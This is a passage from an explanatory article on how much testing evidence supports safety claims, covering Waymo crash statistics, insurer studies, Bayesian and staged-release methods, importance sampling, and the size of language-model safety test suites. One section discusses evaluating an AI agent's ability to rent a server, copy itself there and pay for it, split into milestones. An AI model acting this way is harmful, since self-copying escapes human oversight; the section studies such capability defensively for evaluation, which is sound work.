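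Three crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.04 per million miles. But even the top of that interval is far below the benchmark, which is enough to show that the rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock get larger mileages because they ask for a precise estimate or try to detect a small improvement.

The June figures also imply three crashes, now over 271.3 million miles. The results vary by city:

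| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Implied serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

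The hub lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but drivers who crashed at the human rate would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. In the other four areas, the bounds are below the benchmarks, though only narrowly in Austin.

The count may still rise. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The crash did not increase the implied Phoenix count. The hub counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and lists the severity as unknown if Waymo has not obtained the report. But adding one crash would raise the overall bound only from 0.029 to 0.034, and even 40 serious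 crashes would be significantly fewer than the 58 expected.

Drawing conclusions about deaths from these milder outcomes is riskier. If fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, like serious crashes as a whole, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 of them, with only about a 4% chance of two or more. Two fatal crashes would be unsurprising if the reduction were 82%, as it is for crashes with any injury. There are too few fatal crashes to establish the true reduction in deaths, but they are a reason not to assume that it matches the reduction in serious crashes.

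Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was much smaller, from 169 to 88. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The ratio of deaths to injury crashes is fairly predictable among human drivers, but it may not hold for a fleet with such a different mix of crashes.

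### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because when two human drivers collide, each could have avoided it.

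This choice of unit has a large effect. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet exactly as good as human drivers would have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and would look about 78% worse than them if compared with the rate of 1.9. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 per 100 million miles is a rate of crashes, not crashed vehicles.

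People also don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), whereas a driverless-car company must report its crashes to the federal government. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported, but doesn't adjust the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments.

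The correction raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 74% to 82%. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury thanks to its cars. This is the difference between about 1,024 expected injury crashes and 183 actual ones. Without the correction, the expected number would be about 696 and the difference about 513.

Location matters even more. The human benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so comparing either city with a national average would be misleading. Waymo's weighting adjusts for differences between neighbourhoods, but its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages and do not show how mileage varies by time of day. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so a taxi service that does much of its driving at those hours may look worse than it should.

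Other limits make it hard to apply the results elsewhere. These cities get little snow, so neither side of the comparison includes much driving in it. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its good record on city streets does not show whether its cars handle freeway construction zones safely. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand.

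The benchmark also changes. Between the March and June releases, Waymo's overall benchmark for serious crashes fell from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A fleet that only matched the 1994 rate would have been about 60% more dangerous than human drivers in 2013. Kalra and Paddock therefore wanted analysts to treat the human rate as uncertain. Random error in that rate matters little here, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. The uncertainty comes mainly from missing reports and from the choice of which drivers to compare with.

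### Which human driver?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when its cars replace average driving, but it is less suitable for deciding whether they drive as well as a competent person.

Alcohol was a factor in roughly 40% of fatal crashes when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Removing 41% of deaths from the benchmark, but none of the miles driven by drunk drivers, would lower it to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive about 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. This is only an illustration, because some of those crashes would have happened without alcohol.

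Waymo has also tested its cars against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. That driver is closer to the competent human used as the standard for certifying a situation. But nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive, so there is no crash rate for comparison. Professional drivers would be another useful comparison, but there is no public data on their mileage and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

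Vehicle age is easier to account for. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared 25 million driverless miles with human driving. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The study also doesn't rely on police reports, though Waymo took part in it.

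### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS accounted for under-reporting by removing minor incidents from the driverless total rather than adding missing crashes to the human one. They read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case; otherwise, all three discussed it.

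They judged that 64 crashes of driverless Waymos between 2021 and 2024 would or might have been reported. Over 49.957 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The 95% interval for the ratio of the Waymo rate to the human rate is 0.25 to 0.40.

Whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate depended on which incidents the researchers counted. Before deciding which to count, they had 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos on public roads. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, over 80% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would have reported gives 0.5, or 88% less. Their published rate also includes 39 "maybe" cases, which makes Waymo look worse. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes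 they considered reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

In Austin, however, Waymo had more crashes per million miles than human drivers did, 3.60 compared with 3.48. But Waymo's rate was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million, so the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its hub showed 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

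Estimates for San Francisco show how much the choice of comparison area matters. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles among human drivers there, while Waymo's benchmark is now 6.71, about five times as high. The IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland and does not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's figure does, and it gives extra weight to the places where its cars drive most. The studies also cover different years and count Waymo's own crashes differently. Even so, Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 76% using the IIHS figures and 90% using Waymo's.

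Part of the benefit comes from having fewer people in the car. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Having fewer people to injure is a real benefit, but it doesn't reflect better driving and could disappear if empty taxis add enough traffic. Airbag deployments are a useful check because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

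IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the study used Waymo's mileage figures. No other company published enough mileage to calculate a rate, so the result does not extend to Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo decides whether a car is safe enough in a separate review before release.

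### Disengagements and other disagreements

During testing, a trained driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Each takeover is called a disengagement. Disengagements measure disagreement more directly than crashes do, and they are much more common. Google filed a report on its disengagements with California's DMV in 2015.

But a takeover shows only that a human was unwilling to let the car continue. To estimate harm, developers must work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by replaying the incident in simulation. If d is the number of takeovers per mile, s is the share that would have caused harm, and m is the rate of harmful errors that the driver failed to stop, then

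harm rate without the driver = d × s + m

Suppose drivers take over once every 10,000 miles and catch every harmful error. If one takeover in 1,000 prevented a serious crash, the car would have 0.1 such crashes per million miles without a driver, about half of Waymo's current human benchmark. If one in 100 did, the same takeover rate would mean 1 serious crash per million miles, almost five times the benchmark.

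Showing with 95% confidence that s is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 takeovers, none of them harmful. At one takeover per 10,000 miles, the car would have to drive 30 million miles. It would have to drive just as far without a serious crash to show directly that its serious-crash rate is below 0.1 per million miles. Counting takeovers prevents injuries during the test but does not by itself shorten the test.

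Trends in takeovers are hard to interpret too. The number may fall because the software has improved, the company has chosen easier routes, or the drivers have come to trust the car too much. A cautious company that tells its drivers to step in early will have more takeovers than a careless one with the same software.

Comparing the car's choices with a human driver's has similar problems, since many differences are harmless. But disagreements can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Understanding AI describes an October 2025 crash that began when a routing error sent a Waymo not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it safely. The next one, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet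 onto the road below.

A competent driver would have objected as soon as the Waymo stopped, over two minutes before there was a crash to count. Even then, the crash would not count against Waymo in the hub's comparison, because it includes only collisions in which something touches the Waymo. The data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, but the omission matters more for a fleet whose typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place.

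### Scenario-based testing

Dangerous moments are rare on the road, so waiting for them is slow. Scenario-based testing creates them deliberately, in simulation or on a test track. A tester might have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van, then vary the speed, distance and light. Kalra and Paddock listed scenario-based testing among the methods that could supplement road testing.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software would avoid many fatal human errors. It does not give a death rate per mile, because every scenario began with a human mistake and the software may make different ones, such as stopping on a freeway.

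In principle, simulated scenarios could replace much of the driving. Suppose every fatal error happens in a demanding encounter, and a car meets one every 1,000 miles. Passing 275,000 such encounters would then provide as much evidence as driving 275 million miles without a death. But this works only if testers draw the encounters at random from those in real traffic and the simulator correctly shows how each one would end.

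Testers usually choose scenarios because they seem important, which makes a pass rate hard to interpret. A car that passes 99% of scenarios could be dangerous if the ones it fails are common on the road, or very safe if they almost never occur. This is why reliability researchers argued in 2025 that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Without knowing how often each scenario arises, a tester cannot calculate the remaining risk or tell when to stop testing.

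It is even harder to show that the list is complete. If it omits a situation that arises once in 100 million miles and always kills someone, that situation alone would cause 1.00 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the human benchmark of 1.09. The car could pass every test on the list and still be about as deadly as human drivers.

A developer can partly check the method against road data by using scenario tests to predict how many injury crashes a fleet will have, then comparing the prediction with what happens. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to reveal a large error in such a prediction, but two or three fatal crashes would allow only a very rough check of a prediction about deaths.

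## Can other evidence reduce the number of observations needed?

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is a much harder target than matching human drivers. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, much as under Laplace's rule, t failure-free hours give an observer with no earlier knowledge only even odds of another t. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

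Testing many copies at once can still take too long to be practical. The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement developers see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the flight target, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so later ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and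 Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years.

The limit is less severe for a system that seldom has to act and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Testers can't save time this way on a system such as a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, so a certifier has to replace most of the missing observations with assumptions.

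### Starting from a partial belief

Knowledge from before the test is the most direct substitute for observations. Bayesian statistics can combine it with the test record, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which few assessors could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim under test.

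Let p be the human death rate, ε the lower rate in the assessor's belief, and θ the confidence in that belief. Suppose the car then drives n miles without a death. The worst prior puts probability θ on the rate ε, the highest rate that fits the belief, because a better car would be more likely to produce a clean run. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Such a car is slightly worse than a human driver, so the claim is false, but it is more likely to complete a clean run than any car that is worse still. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

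θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For 95% confidence, this gives

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The table uses RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the classical method requires 275 million clean miles.

| Prior confidence | Clean miles needed if the belief is "ten times better than humans" | If it is "100 times better" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million | 476 million |
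| 50% | 300 million | 273 million |
| 90% | 76 million | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The figures of 69 and 476 million come from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). The number of miles needed depends little on whether the assessor believes in a tenfold or a hundredfold improvement, and far more on how confident the assessor is in that belief. For a tenfold improvement, confidence must exceed about 56% before the method needs fewer miles than the classical one.

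The mileage in the second-to-last row can mislead, because most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the starting belief. In the bottom row, an assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car is ten times better than human drivers needs no driving to be 95% confident that it is as good. For an assessor who starts at 90%, the driving only has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A car just worse than a human driver would complete 76 million clean miles about 44% of the time, so the record alone would convince few people.

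One death raises the method's requirement for 90% confidence in a tenfold improvement from 76 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million by the classical method. The increase is so large because "at least ten times better" includes cars that almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against those. Zhao and colleagues assume only that no car can do better than one death per million billion miles. An assessor who could justify a floor of one death per 10 billion miles, perhaps because other drivers will always hit the car occasionally, would need only about 500 million miles. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, so the 76 million figure could not be applied to them.

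A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. The worst prior for the claim "no worse than human drivers" is not generally the worst for the expected number of deaths, which can depend more on the possibility of a much more dangerous car, even if such a car is less likely to have passed the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question makes the answer too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with logs that record a safety monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. Even assessors who try to treat such a log cautiously can end up overconfident.

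### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with earlier systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them proved free of safety faults after long use. Simulated driving could then strengthen the belief that the new system is also free of such faults, as could formal verification of a simple safety monitor, a separate component that can stop the car without relying on machine learning.

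Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that a developer's track record is usually weak evidence. By Laplace's rule, a developer needs eight successes in eight projects before the chance of success on the next one reaches 90%. Here, a success would be a car ten times safer than human drivers, and showing that for one earlier car from driving evidence alone would take about 2.75 billion clean miles. The earlier projects would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

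A safety monitor is a more promising basis for requiring fewer observations because it can be simple enough to check thoroughly. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that how often a monitor succeeds depends on the situations the rest of the software gets the car into. A monitor that reliably brakes for a fixed obstacle may not help when the car has misunderstood a police officer's signal. An update to the driving software can therefore make an unchanged monitor less effective.

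Updates also weaken the prior if the assessor doubts that the new version is as good as the old one. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million clean miles, starting from 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement, and a new version replaces it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving to reach 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is only 99% confident that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs more than 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch.

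The apparent paradox in that last result arises because the assessor had a direct belief about the old version's death rate but has only a comparison for the new one. Driving the old version further eventually weakens the case for the new one, because a very long clean record fits an excellent old version and a mediocre new one equally as well as it fits two excellent versions. An assessor who can justify a direct belief about the new version should state it and not rely on the comparison alone. All of these figures assume independent trials.

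### Releasing the system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular dependency in which only deployment at scale can provide enough miles to resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Developers usually start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how fast a careful operator may expand.

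They make the promise smaller. The operator no longer claims that the failure rate is below some tiny number for the life of the system, only that the next stretch of operation will probably be free of accidents. The prior belief is that, with probability P, the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause an accident. If it does have faults, its failure rate could be anything. Suppose a faulty system would have had a chance x of completing the clean record so far. The chance that the next stretch, k times as long as that record, will also be clean is

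[P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

The operator then assumes the value of x that makes this lowest. When P is 90% and k is 5, that value is about 69%, and the result is 94%. The worst case is a faulty system that was fairly likely to get this far but is unlikely to last much longer. A system that fails very often would already have been caught, and one that fails very rarely would probably survive the next stretch too.

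To be 95% confident that the next stretch will be clean, the operator needs a P of about 50% if that stretch is one-fifth as long as the record so far, 82% if it is equally long, and 92% if it is five times as long. If it is 100 times as long, P must be about 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing to the operator's confidence.

An operator with a P of 82% could therefore double the total distance at every stage, with no more than a 5% chance of an accident each time. The chance of an accident across all stages is at most 18%, the chance that the system is faulty. The first stage has no earlier record to rely on, so its worst-case chance of an accident is the full 18%. To avoid exposing the public to that risk while gathering evidence, the early miles need some other protection, such as a closed track or a person ready to take over.

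A growing fleet uses up the permitted distance faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles work in a restricted site, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. With a P of 92%, that record supports another ten years for those five vehicles. If the operator instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record supports only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends that to 15 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem before the fleet reaches the permitted distance.

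A belief in zero faults may be reasonable for a slow vehicle on a closed site with a well-checked emergency stop, but not for a robotaxi. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a robotaxi operator could start by believing that the accident rate is very low, and treat it as zero for as long as the difference hardly matters. In their example, the operator is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. A car at that rate has only a 1% chance of an accident over the first million kilometres, so the approximation is harmless over that distance. But Waymo's fleet now drives about a million kilometres a day, and at that scale the difference would soon matter.

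The method also stops working after a single accident caused by the software, because that accident disproves the belief that the software has no faults and the calculated confidence drops to zero. This drop is sensible in the first few thousand miles but useless for a large fleet, because even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident. The operator then needs a method that estimates a rate from a count of failures. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet cover the period between the first accident and the time when there are enough accidents to measure a rate.

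### Searching where failures are likely

With importance sampling, testers test the cases where failures are most likely more often than they occur in ordinary use, then adjust the estimate to correct for this. All the methods so far rely on failures that appear in ordinary use. Suppose one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance on a call, and a car fails beside 5% of these ambulances and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.005%, and a random test of 1,000 encounters with large white vehicles would include about one ambulance and probably no failures. If testers make half of the 1,000 encounters ambulances, they will see about 25 failures. Ambulances are then 500 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 25/500 failures in 1,000 encounters, or 0.005%, which matches the true rate.

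Testers who do not know where failures occur can try to find out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for language models answering school arithmetic questions. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate to within about 10% by random sampling takes roughly 10 million questions.

They wrote question templates with variable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. In a question about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another model, asked about a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, often went wrong when the ratio contained a single cup, because it needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons.

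The search, known as the cross-entropy method, starts by choosing every name and number at random. It then makes the values that appear in questions the model gets wrong somewhat more common in the next batch, and repeats this ten times. The final test draws its questions mainly from the resulting mixture and weights each failure to correct for how much more common its question has become.

In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling to reach the same precision. That was for one model on one template, and the other reductions ranged from none to about 17-fold. The 156-fold reduction also appeared only when the model answered each question 16 times and the majority answer counted. With four answers per question, the same model and template showed almost no reduction, because more of the errors were haphazard. The question count does not include these repeated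 answers, and a certificate based on majority answers would not cover a product that answers once.

Despite the title, the lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured this way was about 0.025%, which is between three and four nines. For some models and templates, they found no failures in a million trials and reported an upper limit of 0.00053%. That limit meets the five-nines standard, but it comes from the ordinary exact formula, because the search needs failures to guide it. The trials also reused stored answers to the same 100,000 or so questions, so they provide less evidence than a million new trials would.

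A search that finds some failures and misses others is a greater risk to a certifier. The correction is valid only if every question that can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn. Kim and colleagues ensure this by drawing a fixed share of the questions at random, which is called defensive sampling. But a small share gives little protection. Suppose a model always fails on one type of question that makes up 0.01% of use, and the search has never found it. With 10,000 random questions, testers would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one of that type. If only 10% of the 10,000 are random and the rest concentrate on known trouble spots, the chance is about 10%. The other 90% of the time, testers would report a precise estimate that omits this failure.

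If a share λ of n questions is random, a test that finds no new kinds of failure limits their rate only to about 3/(λn). For 10,000 questions and a λ of 10%, this is 0.3%, ten times the limit from a fully random test of the same size. Raising λ to 30% in Kim and colleagues' best case reduced the saving from 156-fold to 85-fold, which seems worthwhile if there is any doubt about the search. Importance sampling is therefore better for measuring known kinds of failure and finding faults to repair than for showing that no other kinds exist.

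### Proving part of the problem

If a mathematical proof rules out failures for some inputs, testers need to sample only the rest. Suppose the remaining inputs make up a share w of use and fail at a rate r. The overall failure rate is then w × r. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below a threshold τ, testers need about 3w/τ trials without a failure on the remaining inputs, instead of 3/τ across all inputs.

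For a threshold of one failure in a billion, sampling alone takes 3 billion clean trials. If a proof leaves out one input in a million, 3,000 clean trials of those unproved inputs are enough. If it leaves out less than one in a billion, no sampling is needed, because the overall failure rate would be below the threshold even if every unproved input failed.

Ray and Thakkar built a tool that decides as it runs whether to attempt another proof or take more samples. Their example is a small monitoring program whose fault can occur only when an input is 50 or more. In their model of how the program is used, 99.43% of inputs are below 50, and one automated proof shows that all of these are safe. Each sample from the remaining 0.57% is then worth about 175 samples drawn from all inputs.

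The saving depends on whether testers can generate inputs from the remainder directly. If they have to draw inputs at random and discard those the proof already covers, collecting 3,000 from a one-in-a-million region takes 3 billion draws. Generating inputs directly is easy when the remainder is "all numbers from 50 up" but much harder when it is "all street scenes that confuse the camera".

In one of Ray and Thakkar's experiments, the combined method determined whether a program met its threshold after about 520 samples, while plain sampling had not done so after 200,000. Results were more mixed on a standard collection of test programs, where the combined method gave the narrower range for 64 programs and plain sampling for 62. These 126 programs remained from 601 after the researchers removed those that the tool could not handle, that took too long to analyse, or that had other problems.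 All of them were small programs working with whole numbers, very different from the neural networks in a car or a chatbot.

A proof also applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real thing. Littlewood and Strigini add that if a proof contains an error, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. The proportion of inputs the proof doesn't cover is also an assumption. If it is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, 3,000 clean trials on them show only that the overall failure rate is below one in a million. Anyone relying on the method should therefore monitor how often the system receives inputs outside the proof, which is far easier than counting rare failures.

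### Testing an agent one step at a time

Some harmful outcomes occur only if an AI agent completes a long series of steps, such as renting a server, copying itself there and finding a way to pay for it. Complete successes are so rare that evaluators often divide the task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one, and see whether it can complete that step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give an example in which an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of passing all four in a row is then at most about 0.006%. It would take about 61,000 complete attempts, all unsuccessful, to establish the same limit without the 40 short tests.

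The implications for deployment depend on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the 40 tests show that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the tests support the same limit for only ten attempts. An agent whose accounts are closed whenever it makes a mistake is closer to the first case, and one that can save its files and try again the next day is closer to the second.

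Checkpoints, the points at which an agent's progress becomes permanent, also determine how much testing a longer deployment needs. When there are four milestones, the risk is small and the agent has many attempts, allowing 100 times as many attempts requires only about three times as many tests if a failure erases all progress. It requires ten times as many tests with one checkpoint halfway through the milestones, and 100 times as many with a checkpoint after every milestone.

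Some milestones are not worth testing. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones and can make 10,000 attempts in total. It keeps its progress after the first milestone but has to pass the other three in a row. It will usually pass the first within a few hundred attempts, but it completes the other three only about once in a million tries, so its chance of finishing the task is about 1%. More tests of the first milestone would add almost nothing, because even halving the agent's chance there would add only about 100 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that the agent will rarely complete.

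The reduction from 61,000 attempts to 40 relies on the untested assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in a real attempt, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the prepared test. This assumption fails if the same thing can help the agent pass several milestones. Suppose the agent finds a useful trick in 8.8% of its attempts at the whole task, and the trick then works at every milestone. The agent has about a 40% chance of failing all ten tests of any one milestone, the same as an agent whose successes are independent. But it completes all four milestones 8.8% of the time, rather than the 0.006% expected if its successes were independent. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route.

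Evaluators could look for such a common cause by letting the agent continue whenever it passes a milestone and comparing its later success rate with its rate from prepared starting points. But if the agent has failed every test so far, there are no successes to continue from, so this assumption remains untested.

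## What does a clean safety evaluation of a language model show?

Companies test language models for safety before release in much the same way. Testers collect prompts that might draw a harmful answer, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. They run the model on each prompt and save one or more responses. A judge, usually another language model, marks each response as harmful or acceptable. The evaluation is clean if the judge marks none as harmful.

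Kaur treats a harm rate as a joint result of the model, the prompts, the sampling and the judge, because each can change the count of harmful answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A strict judge flags borderline answers that a lenient one would pass, and a skilled attacker may get harmful answers that a fixed list of prompts would not.

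### What eight test suites can establish

The 59% chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes AdvBench comes from a July 2026 audit in which Kaur compared eight widely used test suites. Kaur based the calculations on the number of prompts in each suite and assumed harm rates, without running any models. The assumed rates draw on published estimates: 8% for common harms, 2.5% and 0.3% for less common ones, and 1% for a leading model. Kaur calls them defensible but not authoritative.

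The table shows how often a model would pass tests of different sizes without a harmful response, assuming independent trials. The first three sizes are those of XSTest, AdvBench and SafetyBench (the largest suite in the audit). The last is Kaur's guess at the size of the largest feasible test.

| Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% | If it is 0.001% |
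|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a model at a threshold of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A threshold of 0.001% would require about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of how often the worst harms occur, such as help with biological weapons.

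Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. If a new model lowers the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and SafetyBench has a 59% chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit puts different kinds of tests on the same scale. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would be weak evidence about harmful replies, however many questions the test had. Kaur admits this but defends the comparison, arguing that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

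Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security-testing company, and the paper favours skilled attacks over longer lists of prompts. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the broad conclusion does not depend on the exact harm rates. Existing suites are large enough for harms that occur in about one response in 100 but far too small for those that occur in one in 10,000.

### When one failure outweighs a clean record

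Kaur shows that whether one harmful response matters more than hundreds of harmless ones depends on how common the harm is, although most people would expect the harmful response to matter more. Kaur compares an unsafe model with a safer one that has half its harm rate, and calculates how much more likely each kind of response is from one model than from the other.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | No harmful responses in 520 | One harmful response in 520 |
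|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.2 to 1 for the unsafe model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the unsafe model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the unsafe model |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. As the harm becomes rarer, the evidence from a clean result shrinks toward zero, while the odds from a failure approach 2 to 1.

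Kaur also reports that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct on the paper's logarithmic scale but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure also favours the safer model. The unsafe model would produce about five harmful responses in 520, and the safer one between two and three. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the unsafe model only when that model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

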